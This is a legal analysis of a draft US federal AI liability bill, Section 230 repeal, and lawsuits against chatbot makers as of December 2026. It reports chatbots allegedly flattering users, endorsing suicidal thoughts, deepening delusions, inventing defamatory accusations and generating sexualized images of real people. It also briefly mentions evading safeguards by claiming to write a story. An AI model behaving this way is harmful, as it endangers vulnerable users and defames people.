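Suppose that in October 2027, with Title VII in force, a 16-year-old boy tells a general-purpose chatbot that he wants to hurt himself. At first it gives him the number of a crisis line. After several weeks of long conversations, it stops giving him the number and agrees with him that nobody would miss him. He injures himself badly but survives. The company's website had promised that its chatbot would always direct people in crisis to help.

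His parents could sue for him as his legal representatives. They could probably also claim for their own losses, since the definition of harm includes losses that result from someone else's injury. His physical injuries and emotional distress both count as harm, and the company is clearly a developer. An arbitration clause probably wouldn't keep the family out of court. The company could still try to use Section 230 as a defense, since the repeal wouldn't have taken effect yet.

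To prove careless design, the parents would need to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. They might propose a version that keeps offering the crisis line however long a conversation lasts, or one that alerts a parent. Their best evidence would be company records showing that the chatbot's safeguards weakened in long conversations and that engineers had a solution. The company might answer that the stricter version would have cut off many lonely people who only wanted to talk. The parents probably couldn't rely on the "manifestly unreasonable" exception, because the chatbot had many ordinary uses. They could also ask the court to infer a defect from the circumstances, but courts can do so only for incidents that ordinarily result from a product defect, and teenagers also harm themselves without using chatbots.

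Title V could make this part easier. If the court decided that the chatbot was an AI companion and the company had let the boy use it without checking his age, the parents could argue that the product was automatically defective. The company would dispute that the chatbot was an AI companion and that Title V is a product safety law.

On the warning claim, the parents would have to show that the company knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A developer needn't warn users about open and obvious dangers, but Title VII presumes that a danger isn't obvious to someone under 18. The parents would have more trouble showing that a warning would have prevented the injury. A notice on the screen might have had little effect on a boy in crisis. The draft describes warnings in terms of what an ordinary user needs to know and doesn't mention warning parents.

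The warranty claim is one of their strongest because the company made a definite promise about its product on its website, and the product didn't match it. Title VII doesn't expressly require that the boy or his parents had read the promise. They would still need to prove that he was hurt because the chatbot stopped directing him to help.

Under strict liability, the plaintiffs would have to show that the chatbot was defective and unreasonably dangerous, but not that the company was careless. If the boy had got around the safeguards by saying he was writing a story, the company could argue that he misused the chatbot, but that misuse was probably foreseeable.

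Causation could decide the case on all four grounds. The company would point to the boy's earlier depression, his problems at school and any other possible explanation for what he did. Many courts have treated a person's decision to harm himself as breaking the legal link between someone else's wrongdoing and the injury, though with exceptions. Title VII doesn't specify whether that rule applies or whether a user's own fault reduces the damages, so judges would have to decide both questions. The chat records would matter a great deal because they would show what the chatbot wrote shortly before he hurt himself.

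### Unauthorized digital replicas

Title XII would give everyone a right to control realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. It comes from a series of bills that includes the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced with Blackburn and two other senators. The title covers sound and images but not written falsehoods, so it wouldn't help the dentist. Its exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary and parody don't apply to sexually explicit replicas.

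A platform would be liable for an unauthorized replica posted by a user only if it had received a valid notice or a court order identifying the material, or had deliberately avoided receiving one. The March summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office describes a broader test than the bill text does: whether the platform has "knowledge" that the replica was unauthorized. Under the bill text, a platform that learned of an unauthorized replica from a newspaper but never received a notice would probably not be liable.

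After receiving a notice, the platform would be protected if it removed the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. Sites built mainly on user uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the replica's digital fingerprint. A platform that had made a good-faith effort to follow the rules but was still liable would owe $25,000 per work, or the victim's actual losses plus the platform's profits if that was more. The $750,000 maximum would apply to platforms that hadn't made such an effort.

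Companies that make general-purpose image generators have more protection. They are not liable under Title XII just because someone used their tool to make a replica. A tool's maker is liable only if the tool is designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, is marketed for that purpose, or has little other commercial use. The colleague in the earlier example could sue the man if he knowingly published the altered photograph without her permission. To sue the maker of an ordinary image generator, she would probably have to use Title VII or state law.

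Even before the repeal took effect, platforms could not use Section 230 as a defense against these claims, because Title XII classifies the new right as intellectual property for the purposes of that law. American Action Forum's *The Pros and Cons of the NO FAKES Act* made the same point about an earlier version.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the NO FAKES Act "routes around Section 230" and would push platforms to remove lawful speech. The draft includes some protection against that. It would make people who knowingly send false notices owe at least $25,000 per notice, and it would limit a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably but wrongly decided that something wasn't a replica. But a platform could still avoid the risk of a lawsuit by deleting whatever people complained about, including parodies, much as the *Zeran* court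 feared in 1997.

In May, Coons, Blackburn and 14 other senators introduced a revised version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The Judiciary Committee approved an amended bill in June. The May version excluded many nonprofit libraries and colleges. It also said that voluntarily using a tool to remove content would not by itself prove that a company knew about a violation. Blackburn's draft lacks that clause, which would keep services from being penalized for moderating content, as Prodigy was in 1995.

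### What would happen to state law

As written, these four titles would override much less state law than descriptions of the draft suggest. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office presented the draft as a way to create "one rulebook" for AI, and Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) listed overriding state law among the draft's main effects.

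Title VII would replace state law only where the two conflict. Title V would preserve state chatbot laws that protect users at least as well as it does. Title I has no provision on overriding state law. Title XII would override state law most broadly, replacing state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but it would keep claims that existed before the Act and state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

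Section 1701's savings clause for generally applicable laws would let the boy's parents bring an ordinary state negligence claim alongside their Title VII claim. A state law written only for AI companions may not count as generally applicable, but it could survive under Title V's own rule. Barnes & Thornburg advised companies not to assume they could abandon their state AI compliance programs. That is good advice, because the draft would mostly add federal rules to the existing state ones.

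### Objections to the liability rules

Some critics think the new claims would discourage companies from developing AI. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, called the draft's ideas on liability, content and platform duties "heavy-handed" and "innovation-constraining". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued that the draft's core provisions would damage American technological leadership, though its first examples were about copyright and a study of nationalizing AI, not product liability. Barnes & Thornburg saw a tension between the draft's language about innovation and the litigation and paperwork the draft would create.

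Supporters say AI companies should follow the same rules as other manufacturers. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley asked why parents could sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful AI product. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a group that supports lawsuits against technology companies, argued that the prospect of liability makes companies consider safety while designing a product. In their one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors blamed AI companies for hurrying products to market and said that "innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive".

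The toy car comparison works well for the boy's case but less well for the dentist's. The boy's parents would be suing over a physical injury and proposing a safer design, as they might after an accident with a toy, whereas the dentist's complaint is about words. A toy car also has a limited number of ways to fail, while a chatbot can produce a different answer each time. If every harmful mistake counted as a defect, strict liability would make developers pay for errors that nobody yet knows how to eliminate. Supporters could reply that the company can bear that cost better than the person its chatbot has harmed. This is more persuasive for a large company charging for its product than for a student giving away a modified model, and Title VII applies the same rule to both.

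Supporters have also argued that people harmed by AI need a federal claim. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* said that consumers currently had "no clear path" to compensation. The path is unclear because courts haven't settled how product liability applies to AI, but families can already sue under state law. Title VII's clearest benefits for families would be a uniform rule that AI is a product, more time to sue in many states, and a ban on contract terms that could keep them out of court.

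## How lawsuits against chatbot makers have gone so far

By December 2026, families, businesses and public figures had filed dozens of US lawsuits over what chatbots and image generators produced. No court appears to have decided any of them on Section 230 grounds. OpenAI raised Section 230 as a defense in a case over the death of a 16-year-old, but no court seems to have ruled on that defense. More often, AI companies have relied on the First Amendment, ordinary defenses to negligence and libel claims, or their terms of service. Some of the best-known cases ended in settlements.

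A company can raise Section 230 at the start of a case in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. It can also list the defense in its answer, the formal response to the complaint, and argue it later. Listing the defense keeps it available, but the judge doesn't have to rule on it until the company asks.

### Character.AI and the first ruling

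Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, many of them designed by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, according to AP's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

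The companies asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She refused on May 21, 2025. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that she said the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" count as speech. She also rejected Google's argument that it could not be liable for aiding Character.AI.

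The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families in these suits, explains in *AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case* that Conway thought it too early to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called this a "punt". The companies could have raised the First Amendment argument again once there was evidence about how the chatbot worked.

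Her ruling on product liability has had more influence. She held that the app was a product, at least for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a missing age check, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let the rest proceed. In August 2026 Minnesota's lawyers cited her decision in an unrelated case about AI image tools. But the decision came from a trial court, so other judges can disagree with it, and she made it on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true.

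Character.AI did not use Section 230 as a defense, although it could have argued that users, who design many of its characters, had supplied whatever made a particular character harmful. One person Fortune interviewed in October 2025 took this as a sign that AI companies doubt the defense would work. That is plausible, but the company may also have wanted to avoid weakening its free speech argument.

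In September 2025, Bloomberg Government reported three more lawsuits brought on behalf of girls aged 12 to 14. Their families alleged that the chatbots exposed the girls to sexually abusive content and encouraged emotional dependency. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, but did not publish the terms. Because of the settlement, no jury heard Garcia's case and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

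### ChatGPT and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court that August. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn users about it, and that the company was negligent. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case summary also lists claims for wrongful death and for breaking California's unfair competition law.

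The parents alleged that the chatbot became their son's "confidant and therapist". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes their argument that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations. They said the company used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to end conversations about self-harm. This design claim resembles the one against Snapchat over its speed filter, because the parents could describe a safer product without objecting to anything another user had written.

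In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot that he had reached out to people around him. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* reported that OpenAI blamed his misuse of the product, cited risk factors going back years, and claimed protection under Section 230.

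The 100 referrals could help either side. OpenAI can argue that they prove its safeguards worked and that something else caused the death. The parents can reply that a system that detected the danger 100 times should have done more than repeat the same advice. A jury could weigh that dispute without considering Section 230. OpenAI would have a hard time using Section 230 to defend sentences its own model wrote.

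Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of these seven people had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too inclined to agree with users. Their claims included wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence.

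The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) order, filed on February 3, then combined many of these cases before a San Francisco court for pretrial work. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties and raised common questions. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that there were twelve at first. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

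Under this arrangement, one judge could rule on Section 230 for many families at once. If the judge rejected the defense, OpenAI could ask a California appeals court to review that decision early, but the court could decline. A ruling for OpenAI could end some claims in all the cases, though claims about missing safeguards might survive.

The suits have kept coming:

- A Canadian mother sued in California in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.
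- A California man with bipolar disorder alleged in July that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, as Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported.
- A Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covered his suit, also from July.

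On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the San Francisco litigation as still open. One of the parents is Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died. Habib told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, and that the chatbot had led Mathias to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer.

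### Violence against other people

Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother, according to Fortune (2025).

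Soelberg's own estate brought a separate case in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to set it aside because the state case covered the same events. Seeborg had refused three weeks earlier to dismiss *Bouck* under Section 230. On April 13, 2026, he let this case continue too, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reason, that there was "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter". The decision was not about Section 230, but if OpenAI raises it in this case, Seeborg could be among the first judges to apply it to a chatbot's answers.

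The largest group of these cases concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. In April, families of people killed or injured filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but never told the police (Michigan Public, 2026), and that the version of ChatGPT the shooter used was dangerously defective. On September 2, students, teachers, a principal and others who were present filed thirty more complaints, which accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

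The claim about the police raises a different Section 230 problem from the suicide cases. The shooter's messages to ChatGPT were plainly third-party content, because a user wrote them. But the families accuse OpenAI of knowing about a danger and keeping quiet, not of publishing those messages. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modeling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims, because a warning wouldn't have required the site to remove or change any post. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can rely on that decision, since the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in San Francisco. They would still have to prove that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn, which is probably harder.

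OpenAI has disputed that duty in a Florida lawsuit. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that a woman whose husband died in the attack had urged the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

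OpenAI has invoked free speech in Florida and Section 230 in California. These are separate cases, and lawyers often plead defenses that are in tension with each other, but a plaintiff in either state could quote the arguments OpenAI made in the other.

Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The attorney general accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and releasing it carelessly, and blames those failures for mass shootings, suicides, professional embarrassment and addiction among minors. Section 230 offers OpenAI little protection against the misrepresentation claim, because the company wrote the statements itself.

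### False accusations

OpenAI won the first major US libel case over a chatbot without using Section 230. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of defrauding the group and embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI in Georgia. A state court there at first refused to dismiss the case, according to AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability.

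The same court ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, for several independent reasons. Riehl hadn't believed the accusation, and a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about possible errors. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless. As a public figure, he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and he hadn't. He also hadn't lost anything, since Riehl never published the claim.

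The decision helps AI companies less than it might seem. The dentist falsely accused of insurance fraud would have a better case than Walters on three of those points, because she isn't a public figure and a patient who read the accusation might believe it and cancel an appointment. She would still have to show that the company was careless, which is difficult if every chatbot makes similar mistakes.

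Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has an advantage that Walters lacked, because it claims to have lost customers. It sued Google in 2025 after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River alleges that the articles Google linked to as sources didn't say this. The case resembles the earlier example of a summary that turns a restaurant owner's acquittal into a conviction. The first dispute was over procedure, after Google moved the case from state to federal court. When Daily Journal examined these cases, no court had extended Section 230 to generative AI output, and Wolf River's suit doesn't appear to have changed that.

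Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued two companies. In April 2025 he sued Meta in Delaware because its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The settlement ended the case before the court had to consider Meta's defenses.

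He sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its AI models had made up accusations against him, including sexual assault, and cited sources that didn't exist. Google argued that he had prompted the models himself and hadn't identified anyone who was misled. This is the Delaware suit that a judge let proceed in July 2026 under ordinary libel law, which requires, among other things, that someone else saw the statements.

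A company's terms of service can keep a libel case out of court. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace specialist, sued Microsoft after its Bing chatbot confused him with a convicted terrorist with a similar name. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration, where any decision about Section 230 would set no public precedent.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In December 2025 X let all its users generate images with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People could tag Grok under someone's photograph, ask it to remove the person's clothes, and get the result as a public reply. A study submitted to Minnesota's legislature estimated that the tool made about three million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. xAI restricted the feature on January 8, 2026.

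Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York that month. She alleged that Grok had produced sexualized images of her and that X retaliated when she complained, including by cutting off her income from the site. She argued that Grok was a defective product. A South Carolina woman filed a class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), in federal court in San José on January 23. She is the woman in the altered photograph mentioned earlier, which Hendrix described as showing her in a revealing bikini.

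By September the class action had four plaintiffs, one of whom is suing over images that never appeared on X. She alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). For the images posted on X, the defendants could at least try to invoke Section 230 by arguing that the plaintiffs are really complaining about publication. Her claim depends on Grok having made the pictures, because nobody published them on the site.

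xAI's first arguments were about where and when the case should proceed. X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas, and xAI contended that the plaintiffs who used X had accepted them by clicking a "Got it" button and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had no screenshot of the sign-up screens. One plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to later changes. xAI also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused both requests in late September, Law360 reported, and he let the plaintiffs keep using pseudonyms. None of this required a decision on Section 230.

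Other victims have since sued. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March, alleging that Grok had turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) identified their case as a possible test of Section 230. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists a class action by five children in the same California court, apparently the Tennessee case with more plaintiffs. It also lists two suits by Arkansas families and one by a British member of Parliament. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

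That filing comes from xAI's own lawsuit to block a Minnesota law that bans apps and websites from letting people "nudify" images of real people. The law took effect on August 1, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on First Amendment grounds, with support from the Trump administration. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, finding that the harm to victims outweighed the harm to xAI, but he left the constitutional question for later (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced that the law remained in effect (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026), but a federal appeals court has since put it on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*).

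In the Minnesota case, both sides described Grok's output in ways that could help xAI against the victims suing it in California. xAI called the output "images and videos that users create". The state agreed, because it wanted to show that xAI wasn't speaking and so had no First Amendment rights at stake. But that argument could strengthen xAI's Section 230 defense in California, where xAI can say that images created by users are third-party content. The victims there aren't bound by what Minnesota's lawyers wrote, and a user can create an image without being its only creator.

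### Design claims against social media companies

Courts have decided far more about Section 230 in cases against social media companies than in cases against chatbot makers. Plaintiffs in the social media cases have increasingly sued over product design rather than particular posts. Most families suing chatbot makers have taken the same approach.

In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against social media companies within 24 hours of each other. The Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms and harmed a young woman, Kaley G.M. It awarded her $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Hers was the first of thousands of similar suits in California to go to trial. The New Mexico jury ruled for the state, which had accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms.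 Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) explained that the plaintiffs in both cases avoided Section 230 by shifting the focus of their claims away from content.

Meta still invokes Section 230. It asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the young woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported. The argument is serious, because endless scrolling would harm nobody without content to scroll through, and because a federal judge in Oakland had earlier held that Section 230 barred some negligent design claims of this kind, according to Benesch, though the judge let others continue.

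State attorneys general have met the defense too, and have mostly overcome it:

- In February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 didn't stop the state from suing TikTok over features that allegedly keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).
- A Massachusetts court held that the state could sue Meta over Instagram's allegedly addictive features. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains that the court rejected Meta's argument that a claim about design must be about third-party content because the features deliver that content.
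- The Ninth Circuit's August ruling against Meta's early appeal, which Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) wrote in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, came in a case that several states had brought. It also let about 2,400 related suits go ahead, without deciding whether Section 230 covered the claims, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, pointed out.

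These rulings help people suing AI companies, but chatbot cases differ from social media cases. Social media plaintiffs have to separate a platform's design from its users' posts, while chatbot plaintiffs have less need to because the company's own model wrote the words. However, those words are often what caused the harm. A plaintiff can easily describe endless scrolling without mentioning any particular post, but a family whose child died after talking to a chatbot will naturally want the jury to read the conversation. The AI company could then argue that the family is really suing over speech, which would again raise the First Amendment question that Conway left open.

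Blackburn (2026), in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, cited the two verdicts as evidence of momentum for holding technology companies accountable, then promoted her draft without mentioning that it would repeal Section 230. The verdicts support the draft's duty of care and product liability titles better than its repeal title, because both juries ruled against the companies while Section 230 was still in force.

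### How often Section 230 decided a case

No court appears to have decided any of the ten AI cases in the table below on Section 230 grounds. The closest rulings are still Seeborg's two on Meta's advertisements. Meta's Section 230 defense failed in *Bouck* but succeeded in *Suddeth*, though Seeborg allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, as Finnegan noted.

One reason for the lack of rulings on Section 230 is that companies haven't pressed it as a defense. Character.AI never raised it in Garcia's case, and OpenAI won against Walters without it. Other cases settled before a judge could consider it, and early disputes over venue or overlapping lawsuits have taken up much of the remaining litigation. These cases are therefore poor evidence that Section 230 would fail if a company argued it fully, but they do show that it hasn't given chatbot makers the quick dismissals that social media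 companies came to expect.

| Case | Defense relied on | Outcome as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (suicide) | First Amendment; app not a product | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (suicide) | Misuse, other causes, Section 230 | No known ruling on Section 230 |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI (murder-suicide) | Overlap with a state case | OpenAI's request denied in April 2026 |
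| Florida State University shooting suit against OpenAI | No knowledge of the plan; no duty to warn | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026; no known ruling |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (libel) | Not believable as fact; no fault; no damage | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* (libel) | Arbitration clause | Sent to arbitration in October 2024 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (libel) | Early dispute over which court should hear the case | No known ruling on Section 230 |
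| *Starbuck v. Meta* (libel) | None tested in court | Settled in August 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (libel) | Ordinary libel defenses | Allowed to proceed in July 2026 |
| *Doe v. xAI* (sexual images) | Texas venue clause; related criminal case | Transfer and pause refused in September 2026 |
| Kaley G.M. v. Meta and Google (social media design) | Section 230, among others | $6 million verdict in March 2026; Meta asked the judge to overturn it |
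| New Mexico v. Meta (social media and child safety) | Section 230, among others | Verdict for the state in March 2026 |

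## What repeal would change for AI companies and platforms

Repealing Section 230 would hurt services that host other people's content the most, because the law protects them well today. A company whose own chatbot generates a false accusation would lose less, because Section 230 may not cover that output now. Repeal would not make either kind of company automatically liable. A plaintiff would still need a claim and the evidence to prove it, and the company could still rely on the First Amendment and the ordinary rules of libel and negligence, though those defenses usually take longer and cost more than a Section 230 defense.

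### What the defense is worth before a verdict

A judge can often answer all three questions in the Section 230 test from the plaintiff's complaint alone. If the complaint describes a post that somebody else wrote, the judge can dismiss the case before discovery, when each side demands documents from the other and questions its staff. *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (Goldman, 2019) cites an estimate that reaching discovery raises the minimum cost of defending such a case from $15,000 to $100,000. That increase would be negligible for Meta but could force the gardening forum to close.

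A company can also run out of money before it wins in court. Veoh, a competitor of YouTube, faced copyright claims, which Section 230 doesn't cover, and filed for bankruptcy before the courts confirmed that it had acted within the law.

A defense that is certain to succeed is worth more than one that is very likely to. A defendant with a 95% chance of winning a $100 million case still faces an expected loss of $5 million, plus legal fees, so it may settle a claim it would almost certainly defeat. A plaintiffs' lawyer who loses 19 such cases might cover the cost by winning the twentieth. Goldman argues that a Section 230 defense is sometimes so obvious that neither side makes this calculation, but that a First Amendment defense is rarely that obvious.

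Section 230 also applies regardless of what the plaintiff calls the claim. In *Doe v. Snap, Inc.* (2025), a child's guardian sued Snap, Verizon and Apple in Delaware Superior Court over material that a man had created and that reached the child. The claims included negligence, failure to warn, defective design, breach of warranty and misrepresentation. The judge dismissed all of them against the three companies. Goldman recounts in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* that the judge found the claims, despite their different labels, all made the same complaint about a user's content.

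Nine months later, another judge of the same court let Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google go forward. Google hadn't raised Section 230. It argued that Starbuck had failed to show damages, publication to anyone else, or the required fault (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The judge rejected all three arguments at that stage, partly because Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable. Google now faces discovery, which Snap avoided.

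Early dismissal has a price, as Goldman acknowledges, because some plaintiffs lose cases that the company's own documents would have proved.

The benefit has already shrunk in the western states because the Ninth Circuit denied Meta an immediate appeal in its August ruling in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Trial judges there can still dismiss claims at the start, or permit an early appeal if they don't, but the judge in that case had refused Meta permission in one group of suits. Cope expects services with less money than Meta to take down users' speech to avoid the expense of a long case.

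A chatbot maker might get little of this benefit even if Section 230 applied. Whether a model repeated a source or invented something is a question of fact, and a judge may need to see the prompt, the sources and the company's instructions to the model to answer it. Meta lost its first motion in *Bouck* because the plaintiffs alleged that its tool had written part of the fraud, and almost anyone suing over a chatbot's answer can make a similar allegation.

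### The rules that would take over

For false statements by users, courts would probably return to the old distinction between publishers and distributors. If a forum counted as a distributor, its liability would again depend on what it knew or should have known. Goldman argues that in practice this means notice and takedown, because a complaint gives the forum the knowledge that could make it liable. The forum earns almost nothing from any single post and seldom knows whether it is true, so it has little reason to risk liability by keeping it up. Online services already remove posts after copyright complaints, including unfounded ones.

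After repeal, moderating posts might not make a forum their publisher, although a trial court ruled that it did for Prodigy in *Stratton Oakmont*. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court refused to treat Prodigy as the publisher of vulgar and threatening messages that an impostor had sent in a teenager's name, even though Prodigy screened some postings for vulgar language. The court compared Prodigy's role to a telephone company's and did not rely on Section 230.

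But few such precedents exist. The American Constitution Society's *How Section 230 Enhances the First Amendment* (2020) explains that Section 230 has always covered defamation by users, so courts have rarely had to decide how far the First Amendment would protect a host.

The First Amendment sets some limits on liability. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a bookseller strictly liable for selling an obscene book. A public figure suing for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Mark Walters couldn't prove this against OpenAI. A private person usually has to prove at least carelessness. Section 230 protects hosts more than the First Amendment does, because it applies even if the host knew what a user had posted.

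Actual malice is awkward to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what a person knew, and no person chose the words. A plaintiff has to show that the company's employees had that knowledge. Starbuck has a better chance than most because he had already complained to Google. Adams lists Starbuck's public complaints in December 2023 and February 2024, and two letters that reached Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters. Google could answer that a complaint about one falsehood doesn't prove it knew about a different one that its model hadn't yet produced.

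Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. Companies can argue that their employees chose the rules a model follows, and that readers have a right to receive information however it was produced. Plaintiffs can answer that nobody decided to communicate the sentence that caused the harm. If the companies win, claims over harmful advice will face First Amendment limits as well as the ordinary limits of liability law.

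Even then, they would have less protection than Section 230 gives a host. Goldman points out that each kind of claim has its own First Amendment test, false advertising gets little or no protection, and judges are reluctant to decide constitutional questions before seeing evidence.

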